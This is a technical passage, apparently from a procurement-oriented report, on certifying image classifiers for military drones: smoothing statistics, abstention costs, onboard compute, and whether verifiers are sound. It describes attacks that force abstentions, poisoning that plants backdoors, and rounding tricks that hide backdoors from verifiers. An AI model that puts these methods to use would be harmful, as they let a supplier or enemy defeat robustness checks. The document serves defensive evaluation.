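Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for the two jobs. To choose a label, the system:

1. classifies n noisy copies of the image and counts the votes for each class;
2. calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the one between the top two classes would be if each of their votes were a fair coin toss;
3. returns the leading class if that probability is at most α, and otherwise abstains.

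Suppose α is 0.001 and only two classes receive votes. With 100 copies (n = 100), the leading class needs at least 67 votes to produce a label, and anything less produces an abstention. With 1,000 copies, the leading class needs at least 553.

The tester certifies a radius the same way as for the tank photograph. They pick the class from a small batch of noisy copies, then count the votes k for that class among n fresh copies and use them to compute p, a lower confidence limit on the class's true share of votes. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), and otherwise the procedure abstains.

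The second batch has to be fresh because the leading class in a small batch may be ahead partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. If the first batch gives the wrong class, the procedure usually abstains.

The lower limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard formula from 1934. It is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes out of n equals α. If the true share were lower, a count that high would be even less likely.

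The two procedures can give different results on the same image. In the earlier example, where "tank" gets 45 percent of the vote, certification abstains because no label has an absolute majority, but the label procedure still returns "tank". A contract therefore has to state which procedure the delivered system runs. In both procedures, α limits the chance of misjudging the vote, not the chance of a wrong label.

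### How the sample count caps the radius

The cap of about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies is one case of a general formula. If a class's true share is p, the chance that all n copies vote for it is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower limit of α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the tester can certify is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies | Lower limit at α = 0.001 | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | Largest radius at α = 0.000001 |
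|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | none |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 2.21σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ |

With fewer than 10 copies, the limit at α = 0.001 is below one half, so the tester can certify nothing. Beyond 1,000 copies, each tenfold increase adds less than one σ to the radius. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

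### One input, a test set and a mission

The confidence parameter applies to each input separately. If a tester certifies 1,000 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most one. If every certificate carried the full 0.1 percent risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 63 percent. A certificate is false here if its lower limit on the vote share exceeds the true share. The label may still be stable within the stated radius, because the formula assumes the worst possible classifier.

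Dividing α by 1,000 reduces the chance of any false certificate in the whole set to at most 0.1 percent. With 100,000 copies per image, this barely reduces the certified radius, as the last column of the table shows. For an image with 90,000 votes for the leading class at σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.632 to 0.628. With only 100 copies, the cap on the radius drops by a quarter.

A buyer who cares about the overall percentage rather than individual images can correct the total instead. Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound on certified accuracy that allows for false certificates. If the procedure certifies 550 of 1,000 images with the correct label at α = 0.001, true certified accuracy on those images is at least 54.4 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. They left this correction out of their published results because it is small. It covers only the random noise, and testing a sample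 of images adds further uncertainty.

A system can make far more decisions in service than it did in testing. If it classifies ten images a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at α = 0.001, up to 36 of its labels could differ from the true majority vote. The actual number should be far lower on ordinary images, where most votes are lopsided, but an attacker can choose images that produce close votes. The buyer can set α from the number of decisions in a mission and the total risk that is acceptable for it. This calculation needs a guarantee for each input. Park and colleagues state an error probability for their faster network, but it is an average over randomly drawn inputs, which is a weaker guarantee.

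### Stopping early and picking the best result

Classifying 100,000 copies is often unnecessary if the contract requires only a pass or fail result for each image at a fixed radius. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires a vote share above 69.1 percent, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to establish that at α = 0.001. But an image with a true share of 70 percent would need about 28,000 votes for an even chance of passing.

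Sampling until the limit clears the threshold breaks the guarantee, because each look at the data is another chance to clear it by luck. With ten looks at α = 0.001, the error probability can approach 1 percent. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this problem with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. The tester can then stop at any time with the same guarantee as the standard method, and easy images need far fewer copies. The paper also gives a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson limit that yields strictly stronger certificates. The ordinary limit is slightly too cautious because vote counts are whole numbers, and a random adjustment removes the excess caution. Two testers with identical vote counts could then report different radii, so the test record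 would have to include the random adjustment.

Selecting the best of several results causes a similar error. A supplier who certifies the same image 20 times and reports the largest radius raises the error probability to as much as 2 percent. Trying several values of σ on an image and keeping the largest radius also raises the error probability.

Choosing the noise level σ by test score can also inflate the score on the whole test set. Suppose five models with different noise levels all have a true certified accuracy of 50 percent at the contract's radius. If each were tested on an independent sample of 500 images, the best of the five scores would average about 52.6 percent. The inflation is smaller when all five models are tested on the same images, but the best score is still biased upward. The supplier should choose σ on separate images before the evaluator opens the test set.

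### What an abstention costs

Cohen and colleagues measured how often their label procedure abstained on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained | Correct among labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

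Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 points, but seven of those points became wrong labels and only four became correct ones. More sampling therefore makes the system answer more often without making its answers more reliable, so a buyer with enough operators to handle the abstentions might prefer 100 copies.

The table also shows why a contract has to specify how abstentions are counted. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. A supplier who leaves abstentions out of the denominator can report 74 percent for a system that correctly labels 65 percent of all images, and could raise the figure further by making the system abstain more. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes penalizing each abstention by an amount that never rises with the size of the attacker's change. The penalty is then heavy for abstaining on an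 unaltered image but may be small for a heavily altered one. An evaluator can use this measure in an acceptance test, where the size of each change is known, but not to score real missions.

Bound propagation has no failure probability α, but a verifier that runs out of time on an image leaves that image without a certificate, as an abstention does. The contract then has to set a time limit instead of a sample count.

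What happens after an abstention depends on whether the system issues certificates in service. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) distinguishes offline certification, which measures robustness on a test set before deployment, from online certification, which checks every decision. An online system needs a fallback for inputs it cannot certify. According to the paper, the fallback usually costs more, may require a human operator, and may produce no answer.

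Suppose a drone's classifier handles 500 vehicles an hour and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge each one it refuses to classify. An abstention rate of 4 percent takes up ten minutes of the operator's hour, and 12 percent takes up half of it. At 24 percent the operator has no time left, and further refusals form a queue. The operator's error rate under that load affects the system's accuracy, so the buyer should measure it in the same trial.

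### Attacks that force abstention

An enemy who cannot change a label may still be able to stop the system from giving one. A certificate guarantees that the correct class keeps its majority within the radius, but the majority can become too narrow for the label procedure to detect. For the tank photograph with a certified radius of 0.63, a change of size 0.6 could cut the "tank" share to 52.6 percent. The procedure would then abstain about 95 percent of the time with 1,000 copies, but only about 3 percent of the time with 10,000.

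Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a set margin. For this photograph, requiring "tank" to hold at least 60 percent of the vote reduces the radius from 0.63 to about 0.51. With 1,000 copies, that margin makes an abstention very unlikely. A contract could specify this smaller radius when a missing answer is as harmful as a wrong one.

Systems that certify each decision in service are easier to disrupt. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, show that such checks are inherently over-cautious. Suppose the system rejects every image whose label it cannot certify within a distance ε. An attacker moves an image by up to ε towards the boundary between two classes without crossing it. The label is still correct, but the boundary is now less than ε away, so the system rejects the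 image. They demonstrated these attacks on leading certified defences. A more precise verifier would not prevent them, because the altered image really is close to the boundary.

A large enough radius on the original image prevents an attack from removing its certification. Moving an image by a distance d reduces its certified radius by at most d, whether the radius comes from smoothing or from a Lipschitz-constrained network. An image with a certified radius of 2ε therefore keeps a radius of at least ε after any change of size ε, apart from sampling error. To find the share of images that will stay correct and certified under attack, the buyer can read certified accuracy at twice the intended radius.

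Counting only images that an attacker cannot force the system to reject can change which model looks better. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the model with σ = 0.25 leads the one with σ = 0.5 by six points at a radius of 0.25 but trails it by one point at 0.5, so it loses its lead when the buyer counts this way.

An attacker with access to the supply chain can do more damage. Lorenz and colleagues planted backdoors in models that then behaved normally during evaluation but failed certification when an image contained a trigger. The attacker can supply a backdoored model or poison the training data. Poisoning 1 percent of that data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, and the existing backdoor defences they adapted had little or no effect. Their experiments used bound propagation, so the figure does not directly apply to smoothing. No certificate was false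 in these attacks, but the system would send nearly every triggered image to the fallback. A low abstention rate on clean test images therefore does not limit the rate an enemy can cause.

### Quantities to fix

For a system based on randomized smoothing, a buyer would have to settle at least the following before testing begins:

- the noise level σ, identical in the test and in service;
- the radius at which the evaluator judges certified accuracy, and whether the figure at twice that radius also counts;
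- the number of copies for the first guess, for certification and for each decision in service;
- the type of confidence limit, and the stopping rule if sampling can end early;
- α for each input, and the total error allowed across the test set and across a mission;
- who generates the noise, and a duty to report every run, including failed ones;
- how abstentions enter each score, with a maximum rate on ordinary inputs and another under attacks designed to cause them;
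- the fallback, the time it may take, and the number of refusals an hour that its operators must be able to handle.

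## Can fielded hardware afford a certified model?

An evaluator certifies test images once, in a laboratory, with as many processors as the budget allows. Park and colleagues calculate the computing time from the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, in which certifying one ImageNet image took about 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, 50,000 images take more than 1,500 hours on one card, or about a day on 64 cards. A test of 1,000 images takes about 31 hours on one card.

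The amount of computation a certified model needs in service depends on the method. If the evaluator used bound propagation, or if the network is Lipschitz-constrained, the fielded system runs the network once per decision, as it would without a certificate. A smoothed classifier has to take a vote over many noisy copies of the input for every decision, even if the system doesn't compute a radius. Online certification requires even more copies, and a buyer needs it only if the system acts on the radius.

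### Time and energy on board

Engineers group the limits on a vehicle's electronics under size, weight and power. A drone's processor draws on the same battery as its rotors, and the weight of the processor and its cooling raises the power needed to fly. A missile seeker must fit in a narrow, sealed body and may have only seconds to compute a decision.

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If one pass through the network takes 5 milliseconds, the system can complete six passes before the next frame. The last column of the table shows how far a missile would travel at 300 metres a second while the system classifies the copies one after another.

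| Noisy copies | Time | Frames elapsed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 ms | 1 | 9 m |
| 100 | 0.5 s | 15 | 150 m |
| 1,000 | 5 s | 150 | 1.5 km |
| 100,000 | 8 min 20 s | 15,000 | 150 km |

At α = 0.001, the smoothing label procedure needs at least 11 copies, all in agreement, to return a label, so a system limited to six would abstain on every image. A drone can gain time by classifying each vehicle less often. At one decision a second, it has time for 200 passes on a single vehicle, but only 20 on each if ten are in view.

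Adding processors also helps, but it shortens the drone's flight. Voting with 100 copies on every frame takes 3,000 passes a second, which would occupy 15 processors at 5 milliseconds a pass. If each processor draws 15 watts, and the drone's 80 watt-hour battery keeps it airborne for 40 minutes without them, one processor shortens the flight to about 36 minutes and 15 shorten it to about 14, before counting their weight.

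*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports timings on embedded hardware. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and drones, ordinary randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies took 91.8 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheaper computer, a smaller network took 691 seconds. The paper reports no power measurements, but NVIDIA's power settings for the Jetson module run from 7 to 25 watts, so one certificate would use roughly 640 to 2,300 joules. At 15 watts it would use about 1,400 joules, and some 200 certificates would empty the drone's battery. At the same power, a vote among 100 copies would use about 1.4 joules, and a single pass through the network about 0.014 joules. These figures are for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and larger images need far more computation.

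### Batches, early stopping and denoisers

A graphics processor can classify many copies in one batch, since they all use the same weights. The Jetson averages 0.92 milliseconds per copy, so at that rate it could classify about 36 copies in the time of one frame. Even if all 36 agreed, the certified radius could be at most 0.94σ for α = 0.001.

Batching saves time more than energy, because the processor still does the arithmetic for every copy. An A100 data-centre processor took 9.8 seconds for the task that took the Jetson 91.8 seconds. At the A100's rated 400 watts, that is about 3,900 joules, more than the Jetson would use even at its highest power setting.

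Early stopping saves both and can keep the full guarantee. In the *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* comparison, Voráček's confidence sequences cut the average time on the A100 from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary smoothing. A stopping rule that Park and colleagues based loosely on the same work saved less, still using an average of 7,281 of the 10,000 permitted copies on CIFAR-10. Both results are averages, but a seeker has to meet its deadline even on the hardest images, including any that an attacker has designed to produce a close vote.

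Diffusion denoisers make each pass slower. In the ImageNet system that Carlini and colleagues built in 2022, every noisy copy goes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 26 million. Zargarbashi and colleagues certify 51.60 percent of ImageNet images correctly at radius 0.5 with a similar pipeline and 10,000 copies, and 47.62 percent with ResNet-50 and 2,000 copies. The extra four points took five times as many copies and a far larger model. A laboratory can run that, but if the combined pass took 50 milliseconds, one pass would overrun the frame and a vote among 50 copies would take 2.5 seconds. The high ImageNet radii of Hedayatnia and colleagues also depend on a diffusion denoiser, so a buyer should ask how long a complete vote takes on the vehicle's own processor.

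### One pass with a Lipschitz network

A Lipschitz-constrained network computes both the label and the radius in a single pass, so it can certify every frame if that pass is fast enough.

LipNeXt certifies an image in a single pass, but on ImageNet at radius 0.14 its certified accuracy is about 15 points below that of smoothing with ResNet-50. Its two billion parameters also take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each, around half of the Jetson's memory. The much smaller LiResNet fits easily but certifies fewer images. Suppliers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which can affect whether a certificate is valid.

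### Guarantees that hold on average

Smoothing usually gives a pointwise guarantee, which limits the chance of a false certificate on each input, even one an enemy has chosen. A marginal guarantee limits only the average error rate over inputs from some source. Two methods from 2026 accept a marginal guarantee in exchange for speed.

RRISE, Park and colleagues' method, trains a second network to predict the vote, which replaces 10,000 passes with one. It correctly certifies 70.26 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a positive radius, compared with 70.88 percent for sampling. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures are 27.43 and 27.98 percent. However, this comparison allows both methods a failure probability of 25 percent. For RRISE, that means the predicted vote share may be too high for up to a quarter of images on average, even after the safety deduction. A lower failure probability requires a larger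 deduction, which shrinks the radii.

To train the second network for CIFAR-10, the developer first classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each of 50,000 training images, or 500 million copies. Park and colleagues calculate that the second network saves that much computation after about 50,000 decisions, which is 28 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. Compared with two methods that adapt the number of copies to each image, they report that this takes about 180,000 and 210,000 decisions, but dividing the training computation by their own pass counts gives about 69,000 and 85,000. For a drone, the computation saved in flight matters more than how soon it offsets the training, since the training takes place on the ground. The developer has to repeat the training whenever the classifier changes. The largest images in these experiments were 64 by 64 pixels.

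RRISE's guarantee does not cover images that an enemy has altered. ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, does cover them up to a stated radius, provided that the original scenes come from the same source as its calibration images. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects 200 to 500 unaltered images that represent the field and runs the ordinary smoothing certificate on each. These images need no labels.
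2. The developer adds noise to each image once and records the network's score for the predicted class.
3. The developer sets a threshold high enough that few images without a certificate score above it.
4. In service, 50 noisy copies vote on the label. The system classifies one more copy and approves the label if its score is above the threshold.

Step 4 takes 51 passes. The system can abstain when the score is too low, or fall back on the full certificate. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and a limit of 5 percent on false approvals, the results were:

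| Method | Passes per image | Share certified | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | Not applicable |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| ProxC with fallback | 829 on average | 72.35% | 2.29% |

The fallback version certifies 2.29 points more than ordinary smoothing, a difference exactly equal to its false-approval rate. The extra images therefore passed the quick check but would have failed the full certificate, though some of them may be robust. ProxC alone certifies 48.53 percent of images correctly, compared with 56.08 percent for ordinary smoothing.

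At 5 milliseconds a pass, ProxC alone takes about a quarter of a second, or eight frames. The fallback version averages about four seconds, but an image that fails the quick check takes about ten. An enemy who can lower the score can force the longer delay. Another variant takes the label and the approval from the same noisy copy and needs only one pass, but its label is random, so the same image can receive different labels from run to run.

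ProxC loses ground at larger radii, because the developer has to leave room for an attack to raise the false-approval rate. To keep it below 5 percent at radius r, the rate on unaltered calibration images must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7 percent for a radius of 0.14, 0.4 percent for 0.5 and 0.08 percent for 0.75. The method can't establish a rate below 1/(n + 1) from n calibration images, so a radius of 0.75 needs about 1,200 images, and 500 are too few. At radius 0.5, ProxC certifies 29.01 percent of images, compared with 54.65 percent for ordinary smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image. With the diffusion pipeline, this version certifies 38.9 percent of images at radius 0.75 and adds no passes in service.

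If a drone classifies 500 vehicles an hour, a marginal limit of 5 percent allows up to 25 false approvals an hour on average. If 2 percent of those vehicles are missile launchers, ProxC could approve a wrong label for every launcher and still meet the limit. The limit is also an average over random choices of calibration images, so the false approval rate with one set can exceed it. In one experiment at radius zero, the measured rate was 5.79 percent.

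The guarantee also fails if the scenes change. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control which clean images occur, but an enemy chooses which vehicles to send and where. A unit that moves from desert to snow would need to recalibrate, which takes about 83 minutes for 500 new images at 2,000 passes per image and 5 milliseconds per pass. That is feasible between flights if the unit can be sure that nobody has tampered with the images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing datasets and monitoring robustness, which can tolerate occasional errors more easily than a weapon can.

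### Replacing the vote with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing, from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, estimates the vote without classifying noisy copies:

1. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how each value in the last hidden layer responds to small changes in the pixels.
2. It treats that response as linear, so that noise in the pixels gives class scores that follow a bell curve.
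3. It approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe random shares that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often the leading class comes first, and puts the count into the usual confidence limit and radius formula.

This reduced the time per image from 91.8 to 2.8 seconds on the Jetson and from 691 to 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. At 30 frames per second, 42 frames arrive in even the shorter of these times.

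The method does not keep smoothing's guarantee, because the confidence limit in step 4 accounts for random variation in the Dirichlet samples but not for the errors from steps 2 and 3. The paper bounds the error in step 3 only when the class scores vary little, and that bound contains a constant that the method never calculates. The paper gives no bound for step 2, which assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 size of about 28, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

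The paper's results suggest that these errors are large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certifies 8.4 percent of images correctly at radius zero, while the figure reported for the new method is 85.4 percent. Both figures are meant to measure how often the correct class wins more than half of the noisy votes, and ordinary smoothing counts actual votes. If both tests used the same network, the new method's formula gets the vote wrong on about three quarters of the images. Training with noise makes actual votes more consistent, but it slightly lowers the new method's reported accuracy.

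Attack results also cast doubt on these certificates. The method reports 81.1 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for a network with no defensive training, while RobustBench lists an undefended CIFAR-10 model at zero percent accuracy under attacks of that size. A buyer offered such certificates can have a red team attack the delivered classifier within its stated radii, and can check the formula by counting actual votes on a few hundred images.

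## Can the certificate itself be trusted?

A tester can check a reported failure by running the network once on the altered image and looking at the label. A report of robustness covers far more images than anyone can run, so the buyer has to rely on the verifier, the software that produced the report. A verifier is sound if every input it certifies as robust is robust, but researchers have repeatedly found that leading verifiers had certified inputs that were not. Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one the supplier installs.

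### How rounding breaks a proof

Computers usually store network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) but only even numbers just above that.

A proof over real numbers can certify a label that the computer does not return, because computers round. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The true sum is 1, but in single precision the computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and gets 0. It would get 1 if it added the two large numbers first. If the margin is this neuron's value minus 0.5, the proof gives a margin of 0.5 for every input, but a computer that adds from left to right gets −0.5 and returns the wrong label.

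Ordinary networks have much smaller weights, and a single operation typically changes a result by less than one part in ten million. Rounding can then change a label only if the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases in networks that nobody had tampered with. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimization solver, and two small convolutional networks. They trained one on CIFAR-10 and the other on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each image, they:

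1. darkened it until MIPVerify only just declared it robust;
2. used the verifier to find the permitted altered version with the smallest margin;
3. added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values until the running network gave a different label.

The attack was tested on five implementations of the same networks, with 32 images from each of two datasets, and found real adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. It worked in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a faster calculation with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the other 256.

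A normal test set would contain far fewer false certificates than 82 in 320, because Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept. The changes in step 3 are about 20,000 times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so an attacker could not make them by editing such a file. For an honest supplier's network, rounding is probably a small risk. To allow for rounding error, the supplier could certify a slightly larger limit than the contract requires, but Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, since the verifier's error can be much larger on some networks.

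### Networks designed to fool a verifier

A dishonest supplier can make rounding errors as large as necessary. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues gave a network a few extra neurons that combined very large and very small numbers. Rounding inside MIPVerify's solver hid a backdoor that worked when the network ran. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that three of eight verifier set-ups missed the backdoor, and attributes the misses to those verifiers' use of optimization.

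Their own attack exploits the difference between the network as a mathematical function and as a computer runs it. They added a detector to an MNIST network. The detector is a sum like the one above, whose value depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. It switches the network to wrong labels in some computing environments and leaves its labels unchanged in others. They tested the detectors that depend on the order of addition in eight environments, which differed in software library, processor and whether the network classified one image or ten at a time. Then they ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images.

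| What activates the backdoor | Environments that activated it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | By design | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The network labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 percent with it active. With one common library on a graphics processor, the easiest order backdoor was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten. A laboratory that tested in batches could therefore approve a network that fails on a drone processing one frame at a time.

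No environment activated the hardest order backdoor, so the verifiers' failure to find it is mainly a theoretical concern. The precision backdoor is more worrying, because a supplier could activate it by certifying the network in double precision and fielding it in single precision. A buyer who ran ordinary test images on the delivered hardware would notice an accuracy of 0.11 percent. But this backdoor can alter the network's behaviour in any way, so an attacker could limit the errors to one type of vehicle. A search for suspiciously large weights could also miss the backdoor, since an attacker can spread a huge factor over several layers.

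### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complex programs and can contain ordinary bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, the team behind the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every case in a vision transformer benchmark. No competitor had a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case and offer a test with known answers. For half of their inputs, they chose a random altered version within the permitted limit and a wrong label for it. They trained each network to give that wrong label by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make it classify other altered versions correctly. They then discarded every case in which the network did not give the chosen wrong label or a stronger attack could find a counterexample. This left 26 networks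 with 206 hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that declares any of those inputs robust is wrong.

The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-known verifiers. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team. A verifier that passes may still have bugs that the test's networks, trained on synthetic data, do not trigger.

The annual competition's scoring discourages false claims. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75 percent of the time. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must supply a working counterexample. A false claim of robustness therefore goes unpenalized if no competitor can find a counterexample.

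In 2025, the organizers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The table gives the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples on the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Strict rule | With tolerance |
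|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors come from SobolBox, whose developer describes its claims of robustness as "high-confidence but unsound" and so does not offer them as proofs. The totals for CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT also rise with the tolerance, because a larger tolerance admits more counterexamples to their claims.

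The 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, require a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. The organizers run each counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organizers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. The 2026 report lists one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer.

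### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Rounding threatens a smoothing certificate when the noise is added to the image. The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap smoothly, but this is not quite true with floating-point numbers. Rounding inside the network is not a threat, because the proof allows any base classifier, as long as the tester samples the same one that the supplier deploys.

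Suppose a pixel is either black (0) or mid-grey (0.5), and adding single-precision noise gives a value between 1/16 and 1/8. If the pixel is black, that value is the noise itself, which the computer stores in steps of 2⁻²⁷. If it is grey, the noise was close to −0.4, where the steps are four times as large. Three quarters of the possible values in that range can therefore come only from the black pixel. A base classifier can use the last digits to tell the pixels apart and vote differently, even though the proof assumes that such values could have come from either.

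Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that the resulting error can be large. In one example they constructed, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They also used the effect to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. In 2022, Jin and colleagues found that rounding alone can create adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for linear classifiers, whose exact radius follows from a simple formula.

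An ordinary classifier is unlikely to learn to use the last digits of its inputs, so these attacks matter most when the buyer does not trust the supplier. In any case, the buyer can require a fix from Voráček and Hein. Their method draws the noise for images stored in whole brightness levels, and its proof holds for the numbers the computer actually uses. It needs only a source of fair random bits, has essentially no effect on speed, and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

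### Changes after certification

Suppliers often alter a network between certification and delivery. Quantizing it, for example, stores its values with fewer bits and so changes the function it computes. In the first bound-propagation example, the input was (1, 0) and the margin was 2x₁ − 1. With changes of up to 0.49, the lowest margin is 0.02, so the network is robust to them. If quantizing changes both weights on x₁ from 1 to 0.97, the margin becomes 1.94x₁ − 1, which is −0.011 at x₁ = 0.51. The label now changes within the certified limit, although the network still gives the same answer on the unaltered input.

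A compiler prepares a network for a particular chip. It may merge layers, reorder sums or switch to Winograd convolution, all of which change the rounding. It may also use bfloat16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. If the chip stores sums in that format, 256 + 1 − 256 comes out as 0, so the earlier failure can occur without a weight in the millions. Jia and Rinard conclude that such optimizations either invalidate a guarantee or require a different analysis, and recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

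Retraining replaces the weights altogether. The supplier has to recompute certificates after any of these changes, and the work depends on the method:

- With bound propagation, the supplier reruns the verifier on the final weights and accounts for the chip's arithmetic.
- With a Lipschitz-constrained network, the supplier recalculates the constant. If quantizing raises each layer's constant from 1 to 1.01, twenty layers give 1.22, and every radius shrinks by about 18 percent even if the margins stay the same.
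- With smoothing, the supplier classifies fresh noisy copies with the altered network and counts the votes again.

The verifier can close the gap between the certified and the fielded network by following the fielded device's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the computed result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the device. This works only if the device adds numbers in the same order every time, which many graphics processors do not do. Alternatively, the supplier can build the network with whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not change the sum as long as no total exceeds the storage limit.

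### Proofs that others can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proof output to the verifier Marabou. The proofs use Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces an obvious contradiction.

The branch-and-bound example shows what such a proof contains. When both sums are positive or zero, the hidden units total 2x₁ and the margin is 0.8 − 2x₁, so an adversarial example would need 2x₁ ≥ 0.8. The attacker's limit is x₁ ≤ 0.3, and doubling it gives 2x₁ ≤ 0.6, a contradiction. The proof of this case is just two multipliers, 2 for the attacker's limit and 1 for the condition on the margin. The checker multiplies the inequalities by their multipliers and adds them, does the same for the other cases, and confirms that the cases cover every permitted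 input. None of these steps depends on how the verifier found the multipliers.

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and reported that it almost always succeeded and added little to the running time. Proof size grows with the size of the network and the number of cases in the proof. If each case needs 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check, a proof with 100,000 cases takes up 800 megabytes and one processor can check it in about 17 minutes. If an image classifier needed a million multipliers per case, a proof with the same number of cases would take up 800 gigabytes.

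The checker is a program too, and rounding could affect its arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and published it in 2025. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its method is correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, but a laboratory has to check each proof only once.

Proof production has so far depended heavily on the verifier, and Zhou and colleagues object that proof-producing tools cannot show whether other verifiers are sound. In 2025, Duong and colleagues began to address this with a proof format that several verifiers can produce and that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. They tested its checker on 400 problems from 16 networks and reported that it clearly outperformed earlier work. Also in 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed proving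 a property on a simplified network and separately proving that the result carries over to the original, which could make larger networks manageable. The competition did not require proofs in 2025 or 2026, and its organizers describe them as a long-term goal.

Even a checked proof normally applies to the network as computed with exact real numbers. It rules out a bug in the verifier but not a backdoor that depends on how the chip rounds, so a buyer who distrusts the supplier also needs evidence about the arithmetic the fielded system uses.

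### Repeating a contractor's certificate

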